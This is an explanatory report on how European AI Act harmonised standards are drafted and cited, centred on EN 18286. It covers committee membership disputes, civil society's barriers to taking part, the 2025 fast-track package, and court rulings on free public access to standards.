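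An outsider can join these meetings by applying to a national standards body, which may appoint her to its own AI committee and send her to JTC 21 as an expert. She can also take part through an organisation that has partner or liaison status with JTC 21. Adam Leon Smith counts 17 of these in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, including ETUC, ANEC and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies.

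Working groups decide by consensus, which in standard-setting means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any major interest. This does not require unanimity, so a single determined expert cannot always block a clause, but the group has to deal with her objection before moving on.

An outsider can change the most at this stage. Suppose a group for people with chronic illnesses wants companies that sell hiring software to have a procedure for handling complaints from rejected applicants. Article 17 of the Act, which EN 18286 supports, already requires a system for communicating with interested parties, so the group would be arguing about what an existing duty means. If one of its members has a seat in the working group, she can draft the clause, answer the engineers' objections and defend her wording through each new version. If she waits for the public enquiry,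 she can only send written comments and rely on someone in the working group to argue for them.

She would have to commit a lot of time, since a year passed between approval of the EN 18286 project and the enquiry. She also couldn't show the working drafts to her members, because CEN and CENELEC keep them confidential. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the drafting more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

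The Commission is also present in the working groups. Seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers, who may speak but not vote or draft. Five of them work in the unit that supervises how companies and authorities apply the Act and supplies expertise for the later decision on whether to cite the standard. Experts therefore have good reason to listen to them, and such observers probably have more influence than many people who vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials went through all the drafts and criticised how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

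### Public enquiry and the votes

The enquiry is the only stage open to everyone. For EN 18286 it lasted 12 weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. ETUC explained in its newsletter that anybody in a CEN or CENELEC member country could comment on the draft without belonging to the national standards body, and could find the text and instructions on that body's website. ETUC also warned that some countries close their consultations before the European deadline.

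The right to comment is not much use to people who don't know how to exercise it. A reader who was interested in the draft but "not part of CEN processes" commented under Smith's article about the enquiry to ask whether anyone had published the draft for public review. A rejected job applicant is much less likely to hear of the enquiry than this reader, who already followed AI standards closely enough to read about a quality management draft.

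National standards bodies vote on the draft during the same 12 weeks and send comments with their votes. Liaison organisations can comment but not vote. An outsider gains more by persuading the national body than by using it to forward a comment, because the body can make its support for the draft conditional on a change.

The working group then accepts, partly accepts or rejects each proposal in the comments. At its plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, JTC 21 presented a calendar with strict time limits for this work. The draft on risk management showed why the limits were needed. In December its drafters were still going through more than 400 "reconsideration requests", and the public enquiry had not begun.

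National bodies then approve or reject the finished text in a formal vote. By this stage an outsider can only hope to stop the standard, since adding a clause would mean reopening the text. CEN and CENELEC can skip the vote after a positive enquiry, but EN 18286 seems to have had one. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a vote on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced its publication on 24 July.

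About 90 weeks passed between the approval of the project and the adoption of the standard, and the general public could comment during 12 of them. The short comment period mattered more because the experts had already spent a year reaching agreement on the text when the enquiry opened. Each change an outsider requested could upset a compromise she had not seen the experts make.

### Assessment, citation and formal objection

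The Commission assesses a published standard against its checklist before citing it. It has hired consultants to do this for other standards but relies on its own staff for those on AI. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements.

The assessment has no equivalent of the public enquiry. Outsiders can still write to the officials or ask to meet them, as Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, did in January 2025. At the Copenhagen meeting, the Commission said that it would now assess all the requested standards before their enquiries. That should keep JTC 21 from finishing a text that the Commission then rejects. But the public will comment on a draft the Commission has already checked, and the drafters may be reluctant to accept a large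 change that could require another assessment.

The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The citation took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* reports that the Commission announced it on 19 October. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard cited under the AI Act and gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

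A company that sells hiring software and follows EN 18286 must still show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data and human oversight. It also checks its own quality management system. Smith notes that providers do this for most high-risk systems, but outside assessors must examine the quality management of companies that provide biometric identification.

Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012 lets a member state or the European Parliament lodge a formal objection to a standard after it has been cited. The Commission must then decide whether to keep the reference, keep it with restrictions or withdraw it. A restriction can remove the presumption of conformity from particular clauses while leaving the rest of the standard in place. A member state or the Parliament can also object before citation, in which case the Commission decides whether to publish the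 reference.

Citizens and associations cannot lodge an objection themselves. They have to persuade a ministry or the Parliament to do it, and the objection must be that the standard "does not entirely satisfy" the law. The group for people with chronic illnesses could argue that EN 18286 lacks something Article 17 requires, but not merely that a stricter complaints procedure would be fairer. That argument belongs in the working group or, earlier, in the negotiations over the Act.

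An objection after citation usually comes late, because companies have already begun to build their procedures around the standard. EN 18286 is a partial exception, because the duties it supports do not apply until December 2027, more than a year after its citation. A government that found a serious gap could still act before providers depended on the presumption of conformity.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

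Europe might have avoided writing EN 18286 if the Commission had accepted the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. European standard-setters prefer to adopt international standards where they can, because companies then need only one set of procedures for several markets. But the Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 because it found "foundational differences" in how the two texts treat risk and in what their management systems are meant to achieve.

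ISO's management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty, and a company considers that effect in relation to its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects a few hundred people a year because of gaps in their employment. If none of them ever learns why, the company may lose no customers and face no lawsuits. Its managers could then reasonably record a small risk to the business. Under the Act, the lost jobs count whether or not the company suffers. ISO/IEC 42001 does also require organisations to assess the impact of their AI systems on individuals and society, but it still starts from the organisation's objectives, and a regulator needs a management system that starts from the legal duties.

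The existing standards also left out some of Article 17's requirements. In a comparison for a webinar, BSI (2026) lists nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on a strategy for complying with the Act, reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. Article 17 requires a provider to monitor a system after sale, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to evaluate its own performance. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets a company select controls from a list. Smith explains that a European harmonised standard may not leave the provider that kind of arbitrary choice.

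The draft of EN 18286 that Smith describes defines "quality" as compliance with the provider's obligations under the AI Act, whereas in ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, quality depends largely on meeting customers' requirements. Hiring software that breaks the law could still satisfy the employer who uses it, and that satisfaction would count for a good deal under ISO 9001.

Companies that have already adopted ISO/IEC 42001 do not have to start again, because the draft had annexes that matched its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001. The Commission can have a large influence without a vote. In this case, its judgment led the Europeans to write their own text, which gave ANEC and the other European groups a draft to work on.

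### The October 2025 shortcut

By the autumn of 2025 the standards were badly late, and the duties for high-risk systems were still due in August 2026. At a meeting on 14–16 October the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package, with the aim of having the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes:

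- **A small drafting group.** A few experts who were already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts for information and final comments.
- **Publication after the enquiry.** If national bodies approved a draft in the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

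CEN and CENELEC said that they had consulted the Annex III organisations and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several committee members still warned of lost consensus and "serious unintended consequences". According to CMS, the fast-tracked drafts concern trustworthiness, datasets and bias. These subjects require some of the hardest value judgments, such as which differences between groups a company must correct. A small drafting group removes much of the bargaining that produces consensus, and the other experts may see the result only when there is little time to change it.

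The Commission supported the package. In Copenhagen its officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, and CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that they stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue" standards. The drafters of the datasets standard were still appealing for more contributions in December 2025, which supports the officials' explanation. Longer meetings do not give a committee more people who can write testable requirements. Delay also harms people outside the committee, since it helped to postpone legal protections by 16 months. The problem extends well beyond AI. Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026) reports an October 2026 proposal to cut the average time for a European standard from about six years to four.

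But expertise was not the only cause. The Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft in late 2025 and found enough problems to require a comprehensive redraft. Skipping the final vote doesn't help with a draft that isn't good enough to reach the enquiry. A small group might write better drafts, so it is the easier of the two measures to defend, provided the working groups have enough time to challenge what it writes.

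Leaving comments to the next version is harder to justify. For EN 18286, resolving the comments and holding the formal vote took 20 weeks, from the close of the enquiry on 22 January 2026 to the close of the vote on 11 June. Judging by that case, the shortcut would save at most about 20 weeks. The enquiry would last as long as before, but the drafters would not act on its comments until the next version. If the Commission cited the standard in the meantime, companies would get the presumption of conformity from a text that nobody had corrected in response to the comments.

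A national body with a serious objection could still vote against the draft in the enquiry. The shortcut makes this vote more important, because a body that votes yes and attaches a list of improvements may wait years for them. Civil society groups would do well to ask their national bodies to vote against drafts with serious faults, instead of relying on comments alone.

The new timetable has also weakened the case for haste. When the technical boards met, providers' duties were less than ten months away. Most of these duties now begin in December 2027, which leaves more time to answer comments. But companies need time to put a standard into practice, so 20 weeks still has some value to them.

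### Where the other standards stand

At the start of December 2026 only quality management, one of the ten areas in the Commission's request, appeared to have a cited standard. ETUC's newsletter set out the position of the others a year earlier:

| Subject | Stage or plan in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Authors reviewing objections before the enquiry |
| Event logging | In enquiry until 10 February 2026 |
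| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry due to open on 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry due to open on 11 February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry planned by February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Redrafting after the Commission's review |
| Datasets | Working draft expected by early 2026 |
| Bias | Working draft expected by early 2026 |

JTC 21 has often missed planned dates like these. The risk management draft was meant to be finished by mid-December 2025, but it did not go out for comment until May 2026. Its planned publication date, 30 March 2027, is already later than the target that CEN and CENELEC set in their October package. EN 18286 took just under three months to go from publication to citation. At that pace, providers could rely on the risk management standard from late June 2027, about five months before the first duties apply.

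The planned standards on datasets and bias were at a much earlier stage. Each still needed a complete working draft, an enquiry, a vote and the Commission's assessment. They matter a great deal to the people these systems affect, because a company checking whether its hiring software treats men and women acceptably will look to them first.

The Act's high-risk duties will take effect even if these standards are late again. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards and other support, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it might fill gaps with guidance. It had no plans at the time for common specifications, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved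 inadequate. A provider without a cited standard would have to interpret the Act for itself and defend that interpretation to the authorities.

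## Who sits on the committees

The experts in JTC 21's working groups decide most of a standard's content before the public sees a draft, so it matters whom they work for. The two published counts seem to conflict. A campaign group found that most members came from companies and consultancies, while the European Commission says that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half.

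### Why the counts disagree

*Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, identified 143 members of JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Civil society organisations had 9%, or about 13 people. Corporate Europe Observatory put academics at 16% in a question to the Commission, which leaves about a fifth of the members outside these categories.

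JTC 21 has no public membership list, so campaigners at Corporate Europe Observatory had to find the members themselves. Their full report, *Bias baked in*, draws on social media, public documents and interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting. These methods are more likely to identify a consultant who advertises her committee work online than a civil servant who never mentions his.

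They also missed many members. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts it at over 300, from more than 20 countries. If the committee had 200 members, companies and consultancies held between 39% of the places (if none of the missing members worked for them) and 68% (if all did). Neither extreme is likely, but the count alone can't prove that business had a majority in the full committee.

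The Commission nonetheless acknowledged in January 2025 that industry "still represents the majority of participants", although it had no official figures. In its reply to the European Ombudsman of 13 February, the European Commission (2026) took a different position, claiming that four groups outside industry make up more than half of participants. It based this claim on a questionnaire that JTC 21's Inclusiveness Task Group launched in March 2025, which asked about the experts' nationality, gender and the interests they represent. In the same reply, the Commission said that it holds no official statistics on the subject.

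How consultants are classified may explain much of the disagreement. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them with companies. The Commission doesn't define "independents", but a self-employed consultant could easily choose that label. In Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, 65 of the 143 members came from neither companies nor consultancies. If seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, the Commission's four groups could have reached 72 members, a majority. If all 24 had, the share could have been 62%.

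Another possible cause is that industry experts were less likely to answer the questionnaire. Suppose a committee has 300 experts, 180 of them from industry (invented figures). If a third of the industry experts and two thirds of the others reply, the survey gets 60 answers from industry and 80 from the rest. Industry then has 60% of the seats but only 43% of the answers. The Commission's reply gives no response rate, so outsiders can't tell whether something like this happened.

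| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Launched March 2025 |
| People counted | 143 members whom researchers identified | Experts who answered |
| Classification | By the researchers | By the experts themselves |
| Consultants | Counted with companies | Unclear, perhaps "independents" |
| Result | 55% companies and consultancies, 9% civil society | More than half civil society, public authorities, academics and independents |
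| Access to results | Public | Platform that requires a login |

The questionnaire has the advantage that experts usually know whom they represent better than a researcher who reads their online profiles. A trade union representative also chairs the task group that ran it, and had no obvious reason to hide any dominance by industry. But the questionnaire's majority combines four groups with different interests. A university engineer or a ministry official does not necessarily speak for rejected job applicants, and the Commission gives no separate figure for civil society. The campaigners' 9% is still the only available figure, and the missing members would have to be a very unusual group for civil society's share to be large.

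JTC 21 could settle most of this without naming anyone by publishing how many experts received the questionnaire, how many answered, and the total for each category, with consultants listed separately. It could publish these totals without resolving the separate dispute over publishing members' employers.

### What a head count leaves out

Any count is also hard to interpret because consultants have clients. Several people told Corporate Europe Observatory that seemingly unconnected experts had supported the same point in meetings, and that only later scrutiny showed they all worked for the same large technology companies. These anecdotes don't show how common the practice is, but they illustrate why "independent" experts may also need to say who pays them.

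National committees matter too, because national standards bodies hold the votes. Each body has a "mirror committee" that follows JTC 21's work and agrees on a national position. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained membership information for three of these committees and found that experts representing corporate interests made up 56% of the French one, 50% of the British one and 58% of the Dutch one. A multinational can influence several national positions by placing employees in several mirror committees, whereas a Dutch patients' association can normally reach only the Dutch committee. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations to JTC 21.

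Microsoft also hosted a plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, which the campaigners raised as a possible conflict of interest. The Commission replied that Ireland's national body had organised the meeting and that a university hosted the next one, in Bath. The venue is weak evidence of influence. Leading a delegation matters more, even though the leader is supposed to present a position the national committee has agreed.

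The time members can give to a committee matters more than how many members there are. For the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21 experts and found that those from large companies tend to work in teams. Academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money for the work, and were often frustrated. The campaigners counted four members each from Microsoft and IBM. Four colleagues can divide the drafts and brief one another, but a volunteer who is a charity's only representative has to miss some meetings.

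But companies do not all want the same thing, so a corporate majority is not a block vote. The 54 company members the campaigners counted included people linked to Huawei and to its American competitors, and a small European firm may fear a standard that only a very large company can afford to follow. The risk from a corporate majority is greatest on questions where nearly all sellers share an interest, such as whether a provider may choose its own limit for acceptable risk.

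### Time, money and two kinds of expertise

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) gives the most detailed account of the barriers. It draws on interviews with JTC 21 experts and civil society representatives, a workshop and a small survey. The institute calls the small number of participants a major limitation. The interviews also date from JTC 21's early years, before the AI Act became law.

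Some organisations could not meet the conditions for joining. Liaison status with CEN and CENELEC requires a group to have member organisations in at least four of their member countries, and fewer than a quarter of the surveyed groups did. To qualify as an Annex III organisation, which brings EU funding, a group needs mandates from organisations in at least two thirds of EU member states. None of the groups at the workshop met that condition, and the Commission funds only one organisation for each category of interest. Access has since improved. In 2023 the interviewees could name only one liaison organisation in JTC 21, and by the time of the EN 18286 enquiry the committee had 17 partners and liaisons.

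A representative who joins a committee has to attend regularly. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented ETUC, estimated that each standard takes between two and ten hours a month, with the most time needed when experts are resolving comments. An organisation following ten drafts at once would need 20 to 100 hours a month. Saint-Aubin also found that people who arrive late have little influence, because the other experts learn whom to trust during the early, less important meetings. Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress said that missing one meeting could leave a newcomer confused about what the group was discussing. Some of ANEC's national counterparts lost their good standing under the national body's rules after missing meetings, and the body then disregarded their contributions.

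Standard-setting also competes with work that seems more urgent. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC worried about how standard-setters would interpret vague requirements in the draft Act, so she asked a coalition of 15 organisations specialising in AI policy how to reword them. She received no replies. National trade unions told ETUC that they cared more about standards on health and safety, which affect their members more tangibly. More committee seats would not have helped much in these cases, because the groups were not asking for them.

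The Commission's grants cover part of the cost. On average it pays these amounts each year, for standards work of every kind and not only for AI:

| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly EU grant |
|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

EU funding for the four organisations totals about €4.2 million. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standardisation regulation found that this funding mostly offsets their costs, but that long procedures, the cost of taking part and a lack of skills still hinder them. A grant can cover what an organisation spends even if the organisation misses meetings it cannot afford to attend. At a hypothetical €90,000 a year for each full-time expert, including travel, ETUC's grant would pay for four people to cover every standard that affects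 European workers, from machinery to AI.

ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025) points out that a company treats the hours its experts spend as an investment, because the resulting standard helps it compete. A consumer group has no product to sell, so it gets no such return. Giovannini concluded that policymakers should either fund civil society much better or stop using standards to carry out public policy.

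Money alone does not solve the problem of expertise. Many rights organisations have lawyers but nobody who can write a test for a machine-learning system. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* tells such groups that they will often need to hire an outside expert. The engineers on the committee, in turn, may not know how to interpret a right to non-discrimination. Gornet found that the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused technical specialists who were already under pressure to deliver on time. She argues that the standards bodies write in general terms to avoid hard choices about values, and the result largely repeats existing principles.

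The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees saw benefits in civil society participation, but they generally did not include help with interpreting human rights law, largely because JTC 21 avoided the subject. A human rights lawyer could therefore join the committee and find it unwilling to discuss her main area of expertise. The most useful member would be someone who can turn a legal concern into a requirement that an engineer can test, but few people are trained to do this.

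### What has been tried

SBS and ETUC started the Inclusiveness Task Group in January 2023. An ETUC representative chairs it, and a representative of ANEC recently became co-chair. Some civil society organisations, a few people from industry and the Commission also attend its monthly meetings. The group had published ten editions of its newsletter by the time the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, and CEN and CENELEC say the newsletter has about 500 subscribers. The group also ran the questionnaire and used the results to propose ways of making JTC 21 more inclusive. The results and proposals are both on a platform that requires a login, so the people the proposals are meant to bring in cannot read them.

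ANEC concentrated on training. Its AI and consumers task force has nine experts from eight countries, who first met in Brussels in April 2025. The European AI & Society Fund pays for it, rather than ANEC's yearly EU grant. In October 2025 ANEC taught civil society groups about fundamental rights in the AI Act standards. The project also included a checklist for groups commenting on drafts. This was timely because the enquiry on EN 18286 opened at the end of October. But the task force was planned for a single year, and grants of this kind are too short for standards that take several years to write.

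SBS has held a more powerful position. It convenes the working group that wrote EN 18286 and that is also responsible for the standards on risk management and conformity assessment. The Commission cites this as evidence of inclusiveness, and it does show that large companies do not run everything. Still, SBS represents small businesses, many of which sell or use AI and may want simpler and cheaper requirements than a consumer group would. Counting SBS among "societal" interests would again give a different result from counting it as business.

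In January 2026, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, a public body that advises on rights, concluded an agreement that could bring in some of the missing legal knowledge. Drafting of EN 18286 had already ended, so the agreement can matter more for later standards. In March, WITNESS joined through BSI, and its staff now take part as British experts. They have proposed definitions and evaluation methods for watermarks in JTC 21's work on computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. They have also tried to introduce the concept of provenance, or information about where a picture or video came from and what has happened to it since.

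WITNESS took the national route, so it did not need members in four countries or a mandate from two thirds of the EU. It brought field knowledge about manipulated video that few standards experts have. Not every national body is as easy to join or influence. ECOS reports that 57% of European national bodies permanently include small firms and societal groups in their governing or advisory bodies, and 27% have no such arrangement.

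It is much harder to show that any of this changed a standard. The Commission's reply, ANEC's description of its projects and WITNESS's account of its work do not identify any clause in an AI Act standard that a civil society group added or rewrote. CEN and CENELEC credit ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the start but do not say which words came from ANEC. WITNESS describes its proposals but does not claim that JTC 21 has accepted them.

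This may be partly because working drafts are confidential, so an outsider cannot compare a sentence before and after an objection. A group could publish its own enquiry comments so that readers could at least compare them with the final text.

ETUC and ANEC had little effect on the text of two earlier standards. After commenting on a 60-page standard, Saint-Aubin found ETUC's suggestions in one footnote. Giovannini recalled that ANEC worked on another standard for six years and changed one line. The Ada Lovelace Institute does not describe either as an AI standard. It also quotes David Filip, a participant in JTC 21's work, who said that even engineers and companies are "lucky" if one to three lines of the final text are theirs. The number of lines is a poor measure of success, because a single line could set a maximum gap between the rejection rates of men and women, and that could matter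 more than the rest of the standard.

### The case for a large industry role

The Commission defends industry's central place partly with the familiar argument that drafting needs companies' technical skill. It adds that companies are the main users of harmonised standards, and that a standard they cannot follow would not protect anyone.

These are good arguments for having many company engineers on the committees. An outsider might demand a test that no laboratory can run, or miss the point at which a developer could easily remove a risk. The Commission also rejects the campaigners' proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Under such a rule, no provider of AI systems could sit on JTC 21, and the committee would lose much of the knowledge it needs.

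But the arguments don't justify giving industry the final say when the technical facts are undisputed or favour the other side. Giovannini described an international standard on how hot the surfaces of household appliances may get. ANEC had collected evidence from specialists in burns hospitals that the usual temperatures were unsafe. She believed the industry representatives preferred to keep those temperatures because thicker or different materials would have cost more. Her side lost, and the manufacturers might describe the dispute differently. If her account is right, though, the committee had the expertise it needed but based its decision on cost.

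In another of her examples, five dominant European manufacturers supplied most of the people who drafted a standard for lifts. The committee chose a colour contrast for the buttons that was too low for people with impaired vision, and the Commission refused to cite the standard. The Commission could correct the committee because the law set accessibility requirements that it could check the draft against. Article 9 of the AI Act gives it much less guidance for judging a limit on unequal treatment.

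The argument from use has a similar weakness. Job applicants have at least as much at stake in a standard for hiring software as the company that applies the standard, but they have no commercial reason to send an expert to the committee.

Committees could keep company engineers while requiring all experts to declare their employers and paying clients to the committee. JTC 21 could also let engineers lead on how to measure an error, and require a wider group, with paid places for consumer and rights organisations, to agree on any limit, or on leaving providers to set it. This would take longer. Companies would still need the chance to explain what a limit would cost, because consumer groups can be wrong about that.

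### ISO/IEC committees and poorer countries

Civil society is weaker still at the international level, where many AI standards originate. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, SC 42, had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was developing another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). In January 2025 the committee's chair was a vice-president of Futurewei, Huawei's research arm.

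National standards bodies make the decisions in ISO and IEC, with one vote per participating country. An international organisation such as ETUC can take part as a liaison, which lets it comment on drafts but not vote. In Europe, the Annex III organisations have the right to join any CEN or CENELEC committee and to submit a formal opinion when national bodies vote. ECOS explains that neither right exists in ISO and IEC. A group must apply to each committee separately, and the committee's national members vote on the application, with no set deadline. Some committees have rejected applications from ECOS, ETUC and SBS. By ISO's count in 2024, consumer interests made up less than 1% of the stakeholders recorded in its technical bodies.

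ECOS campaigns for better access, so it has an interest in this argument. But CEN and CENELEC supported the work behind the document, so it is hard to dismiss as an excluded group's complaint.

These rules affect Europe too, because CEN and CENELEC often adopt international standards. In June 2023 about 34% of CEN's standards originated in ISO and 74% of CENELEC's in IEC. When the European and international bodies process a draft in parallel, an Annex III organisation can comment in the European enquiry, but it cannot attend the ISO or IEC meeting that decides what to do with the comment. Large technology companies have promoted international standards for the AI Act, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Using these standards saves the companies money but moves the drafting to committees where consumer groups and unions have fewer rights. The Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001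 for quality management, which kept work on the quality management standard in the more open European system, but it has not ruled out other international standards that fit the Act.

Groups can avoid some of these limits by joining their national standards body, which ANEC notes may also let them work on international standards. WITNESS has done this and now sits on the British committee for SC 29, the ISO/IEC committee behind the JPEG and MPEG formats for images and video.

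Each country has one vote, so Kenya's would count as much as Germany's, but to use its vote well a country needs a national body that follows the committee, engineers who can spend years on the drafts, and money for travel. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how far many countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania are from having these resources. Skilled researchers often leave for richer countries, and those who remain have less computing power and funding. It may be easier for a multinational with staff in a dozen national committees to influence several countries' votes than for a small country to prepare for its own.

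Okolo and Raji study bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO and do not count the seats in SC 42, so their evidence on technical standards is indirect. It does suggest that attending negotiations is not the same as influencing them. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay all helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but none had signed it by July 2025.

The absence of these countries can also change what a standard covers. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists environmental damage among its main categories of risk, including electronic waste and the threat that data centres pose to water supplies. It also lists the loss of indigenous knowledge. The AI Act classifies risks differently, and a committee of mostly European, American and Chinese experts may never consider whether a risk management standard should cover the risks the African Union lists. Companies in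 Nairobi or Accra that want to sell to European customers may still have to follow that standard.

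## Public access to standards and to the record of their drafting

A group that cannot afford a seat on JTC 21 can still check the committee's work if it can read the finished standard. To judge how the committee arrived at the text, the group would also need the minutes, the rejected proposals and the names of the experts' employers. The EU's Court of Justice has opened cited standards to the public, but the drafting papers remain closed.

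| Document | Who could read it at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | Buyers, and EU citizens and residents who request it from the Commission |
| Published standard without a citation | Buyers, as a rule |
| Draft in public enquiry | Anyone, through a national standards body |
| Working drafts, agendas and minutes | Committee members and a few Commission officials |
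| List of experts' employers | Nobody outside the standards bodies |

### How a private document became EU law

The Court's reasoning began with a dispute over a youth centre in Dublin, which James Elliott Construction had built with crushed stone from the supplier Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked because pyrite, a mineral in the stone, had swollen. The builder paid for the repairs and sued the supplier. A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to apply it. The Court first had to decide whether it could interpret the standard, since it interprets EU law and a private body had written this text.

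The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in October 2016 (case C-613/14) that it could interpret a harmonised technical standard. Under the EU's directive on construction products, authorities had to presume that a product which followed the standard was fit for use. Whether a load of stone qualified for that presumption depended on what the standard required. The content of the standard therefore settled a question of EU law, and the Court concluded that the standard "forms part of EU law". This was so even though a private body wrote the standard, because the Commission had initiated and monitored the work and then published the reference that gave the standard its legal effect.

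However, the Court did not make the standard a general test of quality. The presumption exists so that products can circulate within the EU, and it did not bind the Irish judges in deciding whether the stone was good enough under the contract. By the same reasoning, an employer who bought faulty hiring software might win a contract claim even if the supplier had followed every cited standard.

In the second case, two organisations that campaign for open access to the law, Public.Resource.Org from California and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the Commission in 2018 for four harmonised standards. Three covered toy safety, including chemistry sets, and one covered testing coated objects for nickel release. The Commission refused. Regulation 1049/2001, which governs access to EU documents, requires it to withhold a document if disclosure would harm somebody's commercial interests, including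 intellectual property, unless there is an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal (case C-588/21 P). It reasoned from James Elliott that cited standards are part of EU law, so the rule of law requires that people can read them for free. Companies need to know what the law expects of them, and the people whom a law protects, such as a parent buying a chemistry set, need to be able to check that companies comply. The Court applied this reasoning even though companies can usually show compliance in another way, because the presumption of conformity still gives the standard legal effects.

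When the European Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026, the standard came within the Court's definition of EU law. A charity that helps rejected job applicants can now request it under Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the Commission 15 working days to reply, extendable in some cases. The Commission accepted in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. It has not cited ISO/IEC 42001, so the same right does not cover that standard. If a software company advertises an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an applicant would normally have to buy the standard to find out what the certificate means.

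### What the Court left open

The campaigners also argued that copyright should not protect harmonised standards at all. The Court decided the case on the public interest and did not rule on this argument. Regulation 1049/2001 leaves copyright rules in place for documents that an institution releases. A trade union can therefore obtain and read EN 18286, but it would take a legal risk by posting the full text for its members or publishing a translation.

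The case also concerned a request for documents, so it did not oblige the Commission to publish standards in the Official Journal. But in a 2022 case about cigarettes (C-160/20), the Court held that ISO measuring methods that a directive had made compulsory did not bind the general public unless they were published there, though they could bind manufacturers who had access to the official text.

A harmonised standard may also refer to other standards for a definition or a test method. The Court did not say whether free access extends to those other standards. Without them, a reader might know that a provider must measure an error rate but not how to measure it.

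Public access is most contested for international standards. In late 2024, ISO and IEC sued the Commission in the General Court over its disclosure of harmonised standards that use their material (case T-631/24). They have a lot at stake because CEN and CENELEC adopt many of their standards. The Commission has still kept to a broad reading of the 2024 judgment, and in October 2026 it proposed to write free access into legislation.

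### Who pays if the reader does not

The Commission's reply sets out copyright rules under which experts assign CEN and CENELEC the right to exploit their contributions, for the benefit of the national standards bodies, which sell the finished standards. An expert's employer can keep using its own contribution as long as this does not harm sales of the whole standard. A consumer group may therefore spend a year helping to write a clause without pay from CEN and CENELEC, and its members may then have to buy the standard to read it.

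Standards bodies answer that someone has to pay for secretariats, meetings, enquiries and updates, and that companies that profit from a standard are a fair source of the money. This argument is stronger than it may seem. If free access reduced sales and no public money replaced the lost income, a national body could raise the fees it charges committee members. Large companies would hardly notice, but a volunteer from a patients' association might have to leave.

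How much money is at risk depends on which standards companies buy. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* reports that about 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards, or 14%, are harmonised. If a national body earned €10 million a year from European standards (an invented figure) and harmonised standards sold as well as the others, they would bring in about €1.4 million. If companies bought them far more often because a law backs them, they could bring in €5 million.

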